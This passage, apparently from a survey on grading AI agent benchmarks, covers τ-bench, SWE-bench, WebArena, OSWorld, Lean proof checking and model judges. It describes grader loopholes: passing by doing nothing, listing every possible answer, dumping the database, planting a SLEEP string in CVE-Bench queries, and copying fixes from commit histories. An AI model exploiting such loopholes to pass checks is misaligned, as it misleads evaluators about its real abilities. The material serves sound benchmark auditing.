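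Declaring criteria early can commit evaluators to a bad criterion. If everyone can see after ten runs that a criterion is wrong, keeping it gives a fair comparison on something nobody cares about. Declaring criteria early may also favour those that are easy to specify. The International Network similarly notes that automatic grading can push evaluators towards measuring what a machine can score instead of what they want to know.

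### Pilot, freeze, then change openly

Designers usually revise the criteria during a pilot, then freeze them before the real comparison. In the pilot, they run a few agents on practice tasks, debate the results and change the criteria where needed. They then run the real comparison on other tasks. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, recommends a pilot with human judges, as well as control submissions, which can show whether a grader handles known cases properly. It is important to keep the pilot tasks out of the final score because the designers revised the criteria after seeing results on those tasks.

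A small pilot can lead to better criteria, but it may not produce a grader that can be trusted. In a separate experiment, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with a fully automatic tool on two jobs. With EvalGen, a person chose the criteria and graded 16 outputs for each job. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while the automatic tool's nine checks caught 49%. But each set also wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On the other job, extracting information from doctors' calls with patients, both tools caught only 33% of the bad outputs.

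Evaluators will still find mistakes in the criteria after freezing them. They can then issue a new version, apply it to every agent's runs, and publish both sets of scores. The International Network asks evaluators who refine a rubric to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. In the example with the reasonable but unforeseen solutions, B would lead 55 to 50 under version 1 and 61 to 57 under version 2. Readers could see that the correction raised both agents' scores without changing their order.

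This works only if the evaluator saved trajectories and end states that contain the information needed to apply the new criterion. Re-scoring old runs with a new grader can also introduce new errors. If the change affects what the agents should have been told, the evaluator has to run them all again.

### Open-ended work

A few dozen pilot runs may well reveal most of the ways an airline refund task can go right or wrong. They are much less likely to do so for a market analysis or a product design, where the next agent may produce something good that is unlike anything in the pilot. Progress in AI makes the problem worse, because designers test their criteria on today's agents and then use those criteria to grade stronger ones.

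The evaluator must then either keep the frozen rubric and mark down good work because nobody predicted it, or revise the rubric after seeing results, which carries all the risks described above even if done openly. Revision can also be very expensive when experts do the grading. If 20 agents have each written 100 reports, each new version of the rubric means grading 2,000 reports again.

One partial solution is to fix the procedure in advance and leave some of the criteria open. The evaluator names the judges, hides which agent wrote which report, and shuffles the order. The judges can revise their rubric as they read, but after reading everything they must grade all the reports again with the final version. The criteria may still change, but the judges can't easily change them to favour one agent unless they recognise its style. The scores compare only the agents in that batch. An agent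 tested later may do something the judges never considered, and they would have to start again.

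## How is correctness checked from answers and end states?

An airline refund task is easier to grade than a market analysis because a benchmark's designers can work out the right result in advance. A program can then compare the agent's answer or the end state with that result. These comparisons are cheap to run and don't depend on anyone's judgement during grading. But they are wrong fairly often, in many cases because the designers wrote down the wrong result or overlooked another acceptable one.

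### The test oracle problem

Testing requires an independent way of knowing the right result. Checking a calculator against its own answers, for example, would find no errors. Software engineers call the independent source a test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. In a 1981 passage quoted on the software-testing site DevelopSense, Howden explains that an oracle can be a table, hand-calculated values, a simulation, or even an informal description of what the program should do.

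*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Engineers have become good at generating test inputs automatically, but they still need to know what the program should do with each one. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to check the results by hand.

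An oracle can make two kinds of mistake. Let *G*(*a*) mean that behaviour *a* really is correct, and *D*(*a*) that the oracle accepts it. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct:

sound: *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*)

complete: *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*)

A grader is sound if it never passes an incorrect run, and complete if it never fails a correct one. Neither property is much use alone, since a grader can be sound by failing every run, or complete by passing every run. In general, a grader can't be both sound and complete.

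Correctness is harder to check for agents because, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, an agent may respond to the same request in several equally acceptable ways. A check has to accept any of these and still detect real failures.

The grader is software, so it can have bugs. Chen (2026) argues in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* that people tend to treat a benchmark's grader as the definition of success, and so never test it.

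### Matching text

The simplest check compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. *WebArena* (2023) is a benchmark where agents use copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. Its exact match passes only answers identical to the reference, while its partial match passes any answer that contains the reference. For answers whose wording can vary more, it uses a language model, GPT-4, as the judge.

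Suppose a customer asks how much they will be refunded for a flight, and the reference answer is "240". Exact matching fails an agent that replies "$240.00" or "You'll get $240 back". This is reasonable if the prompt told the agent to return only the number. Otherwise, a correct answer is marked wrong for not following a format the agent was never told to use.

Partial matching accepts both replies, but it also accepts "Your refund isn't $240" and "You'll get $1,240", because both contain the characters 240. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent can also pass by listing every possible answer. In 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the grader looks for text copied from the database, so an agent could pass by sending the customer the whole database.

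A better check for this question would require the agent to put the amount in a separate field, then compare that field with the correct answer as a number. Then 240.00 matches 240, but 1,240 doesn't. Separate fields work for prices, dates and names, but not for an explanation of why the customer qualifies for a refund.

### Comparing end states

If the agent's job is to change something, the designers can check the change itself. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls this final-state evaluation: the agent solves a task if the environment ends in a state equivalent to the one that a reference sequence of tool calls would produce. On τ-bench, the grader works roughly like this:

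1. It computes a hash of the database as the agent left it.
2. It resets the database to its starting state and carries out the reference actions.
3. It computes a hash of the result and compares the two hashes.

The run passes if the hashes match and the agent's messages contain the required facts. In the flight case, the reference actions cancel the six-hour-old booking and refund $240 to the original card, and the required fact is the amount. The grader would treat some possible runs as follows:

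| What the agent did | Grade | Deserved grade |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the booking, refunded the card and stated the amount | Pass | Pass |
| Did the same, but also cancelled the customer's other booking | Fail | Fail |
| Sent the refund to a different card | Fail | Fail |
| Did everything right, but said the money would arrive tomorrow when it takes a week | Pass | Fail |
| Refunded the original card in two payments that add up to $240 | Fail | Pass |

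The comparison catches unrequested changes because it covers the whole database. WebArena's grader checks only selected parts of a page or database, so an agent could post the right comment, delete someone else's, and still pass. However, comparing the whole database can cause a false fail over a harmless difference, such as splitting the refund into two payments. Excluding some fields from the comparison can prevent such false fails, but it increases the risk of false passes.

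The false promise about tomorrow passes the check because the message contains the right amount. A designer could add the arrival date to the list of required facts, but nobody can list every false thing an agent might say.

Answer keys can reject equally good alternatives in real tasks too. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a τ-bench task in which the agent books a flight for a customer entitled to three free bags. The answer key accepted a booking with no bags but rejected the same booking with three, although the researchers judged both valid.

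### A grader that compared the answer with itself

τ-bench's grader doesn't restore the agent's database after carrying out the reference actions. This is harmless if the grader runs only once, because it records the agent's result before taking those actions. But Chen's software graded each run again after the session had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the grader compared the reference solution with itself.

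Of 4,320 retail runs, 4,194 passed this database check. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded tool calls on a clean database, only 2,883 passed, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 percentage points across the four agents and changed which one ranked first. τ-bench's own software uses the first result, so its scores don't have this error.

τ²-Bench avoids the problem by replaying both the agent's calls and the reference calls in new environments. But as Chen notes, replay can fail as well, for instance when a tool's reply depends on the time of day.

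### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help designers find such faults. Its two main requirements are links in a chain:

the agent has the ability ⇔ it solves the task ⇔ the grader passes it

Task validity, the first link, means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to measure. It is missing when an agent can find the answer key in a file, or when a capable agent fails because a website blocks it. Outcome validity, the second link, means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent solved the task. Barr and colleagues call such a grader sound and complete.

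Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity and seven in outcome validity, including SWE-bench, whose tests can miss errors in a fix. All ten had weaknesses in their reporting of results, and eight had unacknowledged flaws in their design or implementation.

In τ-bench, an agent can pass many of the airline tasks by doing nothing. In 38% of them, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the right end state is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. On the retail tasks, doing nothing scores only 6%.

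An agent that does nothing can pass some of τ-bench's tasks, but the scores are still somewhat informative because an agent can pass the other tasks only by changing the database correctly. An agent that wrongly refuses many requests will still score higher than it should. On a set of 50 tasks where doing nothing passes 19, a score of 50% could mean that the agent solved only six of the 31 tasks that require action.

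Zhu and colleagues found other graders that checked only for signs of success. One was in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in web applications. One type of attack tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, so that the delay reveals the answer. The grader looked only for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. This flaw raised the measured performance by 32.5%.

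The checklist can miss flaws in a benchmark. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks for verifying its answer keys because the benchmark's designers had described checking them by hand. They also accepted that each task had only one correct final database. Later audits contradicted both judgments.

### What later versions of τ-bench fixed

Cuadron and colleagues, at Amazon, reviewed all of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks by hand and found that some answer keys broke the airline's policy. One required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer didn't want to do. In at least three other tasks, the key called for no changes when the agent should have cancelled, changed or booked a flight, so an agent that did nothing passed and one that did the job failed.

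Many instructions were also too vague. A simulated customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when they had two on file and the grader accepted only one. The researchers judged that 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks lacked necessary detail. They corrected the keys, added detail to the instructions, and allowed several end states where more than one was valid. They then tested three models on both versions:

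| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 went from last place to first. The original scores were so close that their order meant little, but the corrected scores differ by up to 20 points, so the faulty tasks probably hid a real difference between the models. Some of the increase in scores may come from the clearer instructions, which make the tasks easier as well as fairer. Real customers are often vague, and a good agent would ask which card they meant.

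Another option is to delete faulty tasks instead of repairing them. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* is a leaderboard for all 50 tasks, 24 of which have known faults, and its best accuracy is 58.8%. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26, and its best accuracy is 83.1%. Deletion avoids arguments about how to rewrite a task, but with only 26 tasks, each one counts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy.

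Barres and colleagues updated the official benchmark in March 2026, when they released τ³-Bench. They used Amazon's audit and suggestions from others, including Anthropic, to correct wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks in the airline, retail and telecom sets.

Better answer keys can't fully prevent an agent from passing by doing nothing, so the grader still has to check that the agent told the customer it couldn't cancel. Evaluators can also run a do-nothing agent and publish its score next to the other agents' scores.

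Chen extends this idea to a small set of runs whose correct grades are known in advance. The grader should fail a run that accomplishes nothing and a run in which the agent says the right words without making the required changes. It should pass the reference solution and an answer that uses an accepted alternative spelling. Chen combined these tests with checks that grading leaves the database intact, then planted faults in three graders. The full set of checks caught 54 of the 57 faults that measurably changed a grader's behaviour. Chen designed both the faults and the checks, so the catch rate for unknown faults could be much lower.

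### How many recorded failures are real?

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents had really failed in 150 runs that benchmarks had graded as failures. The runs came from five benchmarks for agents that operate a browser or a desktop computer.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, reviewed each run's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 where the models disagreed on the verdict or on the cause of failure. The reviewers settled disagreements by majority vote. For the other 46 runs, the researchers used the models' shared verdict.

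| Benchmark | Type of task | Runs | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop software | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Copies of websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Websites, with images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Questions about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
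| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

Of all the verdicts, 10.7% were wrong because the grader rejected a good result, and 4.7% because the task was broken. The evidence for another five runs was unclear.

The type of error depended on the type of check. WebArena's text matching rejected a correct list of the five posts recommending a single book. OSWorld's graders compared the computer's final state with the one the designers expected and missed other valid solutions. One OSWorld task also required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. AssistantBench agents use the live web, where one search for a restaurant ran into a search-engine error and then an anti-bot test. WorkArena checks specific records and fields in a business database, and the reviewers found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, which is too few to rule them out.

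The overall figure is rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and on the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found eight grader errors instead of 14, and Claude found six instead of ten.

Dong and colleagues examined only recorded failures, so their audit can't show how many recorded successes were false passes, or therefore whether the benchmarks' scores are too low overall. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. If a tenth of its 40 failures were really correct, its true score would be 64%. But if a tenth of its 60 passes were wrong as well, it would be 58%.

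Broken tasks also make up a larger share of failures as agents improve. If five tasks in 100 are impossible, they account for a tenth of the failures of an agent that scores 50%, and half of the failures of one that scores 90%. Small faults that hardly mattered when a benchmark was new can therefore later determine how the top agents rank.

### Repaired web and desktop benchmarks

WebArena and OSWorld both have repaired versions. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), the developers of WebArena Verified audited the tasks and reference answers, kept the data under version control, and used graders that give the same result every time. One grader checks the agent's response, and another checks the browser's requests to the website to see whether the agent submitted the right change.

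The second grader can also misjudge a task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests a system called Baya, which can act through a website's programming interface instead of clicking buttons. Baya can create a requested forum post correctly and still fail, because the grader checks for a request that the browser never sends. The researchers therefore went back to checking the outcome for such tasks, using the corrected instructions.

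Scores on the repaired version aren't always comparable either, because studies use different sets of tasks. That study's main evaluation used 581 tasks, while *Web$hell* (2026) used 789 of the 812 because the other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that the researchers couldn't download.

Few studies seem to have compared the same agents on the old and repaired versions of WebArena or OSWorld, so the effect of the repairs is hard to measure. For WebArena, it is unclear even whether the repairs would raise or lower scores. Zhu and colleagues estimated that its original graders made scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high, partly because the language-model judge accepted an empty reply on impossible tasks. But Dong and colleagues found that about a fifth of the WebArena runs they checked that had been marked as failures had actually succeeded.

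The original OSWorld probably understated what agents could do. Zhu and colleagues found that redesigned websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser, which lowered one leading agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. Repairs don't seem to have solved everything. When Dong and colleagues audited runs from the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, 17.5% of the verdicts on those runs were still wrong.

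Terminal-Bench (2026) provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. In May it released version 2.1, which fixed 28 of its 89 command-line tasks. Most of the agents it compared scored higher on the new version, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%.

Repairs may tend to raise scores partly because of how people find the faults. A developer whose agent fails a task has good reason to read the run and complain about the grader, but few developers would investigate an undeserved pass. An auditor would need to sample passes as well as failures to find both kinds of error.

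## How is correctness checked for code and proofs?

Benchmarks run an agent's code and test what it does. Comparing the code with a reference solution would fail many good answers, because two correct programs can look completely different. Mathematicians and some software engineers can use a stricter check, in which a computer verifies a proof that covers every possible case. Both methods rely on someone writing the right tests or the right statement to prove.

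### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or change request) with the code a developer later wrote to resolve it. The agent gets the issue and the project as it was before the fix, and returns a patch. It doesn't see the developer's fix or the tests.

The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, which Brand and Denain (2025) describe in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*:

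- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the agent has resolved the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests already pass and should keep passing. They guard against a fix that breaks something else.

The patch has to pass every test in both sets, so this is a gated score. The second set is limited because the grader runs only the tests in files that the developer changed along with the fix, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass.

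### A wrong patch that passes

Suppose a program applies a simplified version of the airline's cancellation rules from the flight example. Someone reports that it ignores the 24-hour rule, and an agent submits this patch:

```python
def can_cancel(hours, cabin, insured):
    if hours <= 24:
        return True
    elif cabin == "business":
        return insured
    else:
        return insured
```

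The agent has added the 24-hour rule but has also made business customers need insurance. The developer wrote tests for three kinds of ticket:

| Ticket | Right answer | Old code | Agent's patch | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, uninsured, 6 hours old | Yes | No | Yes | Fail-to-pass |
| Economy, uninsured, 3 days old | No | No | No | Pass-to-pass |
| Economy, insured, 3 days old | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass-to-pass |
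| Business, uninsured, 3 days old | Yes | Yes | No | None |

The patch passes all three tests, although it stops some business customers from cancelling. No test ever reaches the faulty branch.

Real cases are often harder to spot because the fault lies in another function. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch to the web framework Django that changed how it escapes special characters in text. Another function, `urlize()`, has to reverse the escaping before it processes web addresses, so it needed to change too. The tests checked only the escaped text, so the patch passed without that change.

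### A right patch that fails

In the airline example, the developer might have put the 24-hour rule into a new function called `in_free_window` and written a test file that imports it. Suppose another agent writes the rule directly inside `can_cancel` and handles every ticket correctly. Its code has no `in_free_window`, so the test file stops with an import error before it tests anything. The grader then fails the patch, even though the issue never mentioned a function by that name.

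OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task in which the agent must make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue description doesn't mention. In another task, the developer had fixed three issues at once. The agent sees only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

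Some cases are less clear, because programmers have to infer some requirements that nobody wrote down. Brand and Denain found a task with an issue that described a problem with negative hours, but its tests also checked negative minutes. They were deliberately strict and counted the task as flawed, though a careful programmer would probably have handled both. Estimates of how many tasks are unfair therefore depend partly on how much an evaluator expects an agent to infer.

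### How many accepted patches are wrong?

To find false passes, researchers have written extra tests and rerun patches that the benchmark had accepted. UTBoost, a tool that uses language models to write the tests, exposed 345 wrong patches on SWE-bench. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for fairness, it strengthened the tests for only ten tasks. But the top agents had close scores, so the extra tests changed 24% of the ranks in the leaderboard's top 50, as UTBoost's co-author Zhu reports in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

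Two of UTBoost's other developers then helped build a more aggressive successor. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthen the tests for each task in three steps:

1. A language model writes new tests from the issue, the reference fix and the existing tests. It then loosens any that demand irrelevant details, such as the exact wording of an error message.
2. A program finds lines of code related to the fix that no test has run, and the model writes tests for them.
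3. The model writes "mutants", which are patches that contain a subtle error but pass the original tests. If a wrong mutant also passes the new tests, the model adds a test to catch it. If a mutant turns out to be a correct alternative and fails, the model loosens the test that rejected it.

Three language models vote on whether each mutant is equivalent to the reference fix, so the stronger tests still depend partly on models' judgement.

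Yu and colleagues used the new tests to check 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. Success rates fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points, and the top agent dropped to fifth:

| Agent (all from 2025) | Original tests | With UTBoost's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests | Rank, original to SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
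| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 77.8% | 62.2% | 1 to 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.8% | 65.4% | 2 to 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 75.6% | 61.2% | 3 to 8 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 76.2% | 63.8% | 4 to 3 |

The method strengthened a similar share of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger code changes. Difficult tasks therefore don't seem to come with better tests.

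Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches from a GPT-4 agent, which found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed the tests. A separate study, of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, found that an average of 7.8% of accepted patches were wrong. These studies covered different agents and used different methods, so the difference in estimates doesn't show that agents have got worse.

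The 20% could be too high, because new tests can reject good patches. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and found 53 whose new tests were tied to particular behaviour of the reference fix. They revised or removed those tests, but the count of rejected patches still depends on the revised tests being fair. The 20% could also be too low, because some wrong patches may pass the new tests.

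Developers can disagree about whether a patch that fails a test is wrong. One Django task asks for a change in how the framework passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret". Yu and colleagues added a test with a password that wasn't text, and 25 previously accepted patches failed because they didn't convert it to text. The reference fix does convert it, but the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords. Some developers would therefore call the failure a bug, while others would consider the input unlikely.

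No set of tests covers everything that matters about a patch, and a project's maintainers may reject one that passes them all.

### OpenAI's two audits

In August 2024, OpenAI released a screened set of SWE-bench problems with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems, three to each problem, and OpenAI kept 500. In June 2025, Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that only 5% to 10% of the 500 were flawed.

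In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the code, in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

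The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed. It represents 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the 500. That is still well above Brand and Denain's estimate, and the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit may contain more faults.

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. This makes overly strict tests even more misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from Django's later release. An agent that solved the problem without that parameter would have failed the tests.

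OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It had three parts:

1. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
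2. Investigator agents examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell an unfair requirement from one that a programmer could work out. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
3. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

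OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Most of the faults fell into four groups, which affect scores in different ways:

| Fault | What happens | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand details of the code that the prompt doesn't specify | False fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce and that agents can't reasonably infer | False fail |
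| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass | False pass |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False fail |

A misleading prompt can also cause a false pass if an agent ignores the request and happens to do what the tests check for.

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the investigator agents. Both figures may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another audit that covered the whole set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", because an agent can easily solve a broken task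 whose tests are too lenient.

Models must be passing many of the broken tasks. If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, but a model with a pass rate of 80.3% passes 587. At least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers' count is right. Some of these passes may come from lenient tests or good guesses, and others from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

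This makes it hard to say what the model would score on a repaired benchmark. Using the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it could have passed anywhere from 73% of the 531 sound tasks (387, if it also passed all the broken ones) to 100%. This range assumes that the grader was right about every sound task.

OpenAI blames the way designers build such benchmarks. Developers wrote the original tests to check one particular change, and had no reason to make them accept every other correct solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. That should help, but expert screening didn't make SWE-bench Verified reliable, and new tests can also miss a branch or assume a particular function name.

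### How a formal proof is checked

Tests run a program on particular inputs, so they can miss faults that appear only on other inputs. A formal proof can cover every input. The author writes the claim and its proof in a language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step is missing.

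*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives an example of how strict this checking is. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a long proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different positive square numbers. A journal reviewer thought it probably contained a subtle mistake but didn't look for one, and suggested putting it into Lean. Fukui did this with the help of coding agents. Lean accepted the earlier steps, but the last one depended on a claim that the manuscript had never proved.

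The kernel can also check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, written with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, accompanied by a four-page note. According to Fukui, dozens of people rebuilt it within a day, and the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, jointly certified both the statement and the proof.

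Anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the process by compiling the code, listing its axioms, comparing the statement with the intended one, and running the proof through the kernel again. The list of axioms matters because a proof can assume something as an axiom instead of proving it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) explains that unsound content can enter a Lean proof only through a declared axiom or a few special commands, so a reader can look for these without following the argument.

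The kernel is software and can have bugs. Lean has had at least one that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs. For the Riemann hypothesis, several independently written checkers also accepted the proof, and two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. An error that got past all of these would be very surprising.

### Is it the right statement?

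The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement means what its author intended. Suppose an airline asks an agent for a cancellation function, with a proof that the function never lets an uninsured economy customer cancel after 24 hours. A function that refuses every request meets this requirement, and the proof is easy. The airline forgot to require that eligible customers can cancel.

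The mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how easily this can happen in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. Buzzard gives a version in Lean that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed.

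Someone would discover this mistake when they tried to prove the statement and couldn't. A mistake that leaves the statement true but too weak is more dangerous. If the author excluded zero but wrote *n* = 4 instead of *n* ≥ 3, Lean would accept a valid proof, but only of a case that Fermat proved in the seventeenth century.

Readers can also assume that the Lean code covers more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of the papers presents a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Lean's kernel hasn't checked the full result, though it may well be correct.

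OpenAI's computer-checked Yang–Mills proof of October 2026 had a similar problem. The proof establishes that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. A committee of five experts checked whether the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version matched the informal account (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

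In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues write that a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was a bit too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, because some other theory might have satisfied the theorem too. The committee therefore wrote stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them, which showed that the construction had been right all along.

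The Riemann hypothesis was easier to certify because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it, written years before anyone had a proof to judge. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's proof established exactly that statement.

Many results have no such statement ready. In another October announcement, the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Stating it takes about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. Presumably, if one of those groups were wrongly defined, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But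 the proof wouldn't catch a mistake that made the list too broad, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

Researchers have also tried to automate this check. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, a study of 100 conjectures, one language model translates the Lean statement back into literal English, with instructions to preserve any mistakes. A second model compares the translation with the original conjecture and lists differences, such as a missing condition or a changed conclusion. This could save experts a lot of reading, but either model may overlook a difference, and the kernel can't detect it.

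## Can a language model judge whether an agent succeeded?

Tests and formal proofs need someone to write down exactly what counts as a correct result. Where that is too hard or too slow, many benchmarks use a language model to read the record of a run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Its verdicts often match human judgments, but they are much less reliable when an agent confidently claims to have done something it didn't do.

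### How a model judge works

The evaluator gives the judge the task and some record of what the agent did, then asks for a verdict. For the flight refund, the prompt might contain the customer's request, the airline's policy and the full conversation, followed by a question such as "Did the agent complete the task?" The judge usually writes out its reasoning and answers yes or no. It may instead give a probability or a score out of five, and the evaluator then chooses a threshold for passing.

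Judges differ most in what they get to see, and each kind of evidence has gaps:

| What the judge sees | What it could miss in the flight case |
|---|---|
| The agent's final message | Whether the agent cancelled anything |
| The trajectory | A cancellation that failed without an error message |
| Screenshots | A change that never appeared on the screen |
| A reference solution | A valid alternative, such as two refunds that add up to the fare |
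| A rubric | Any fault that the rubric doesn't mention |
| The end state, through its own tools | Whether the customer confirmed before the agent cancelled |

Evaluators often combine several of these methods. For example, Koc and colleagues describe a judge for ShellBench that opens the submitted file or application and grades one rubric criterion per turn, without seeing the reference answer.

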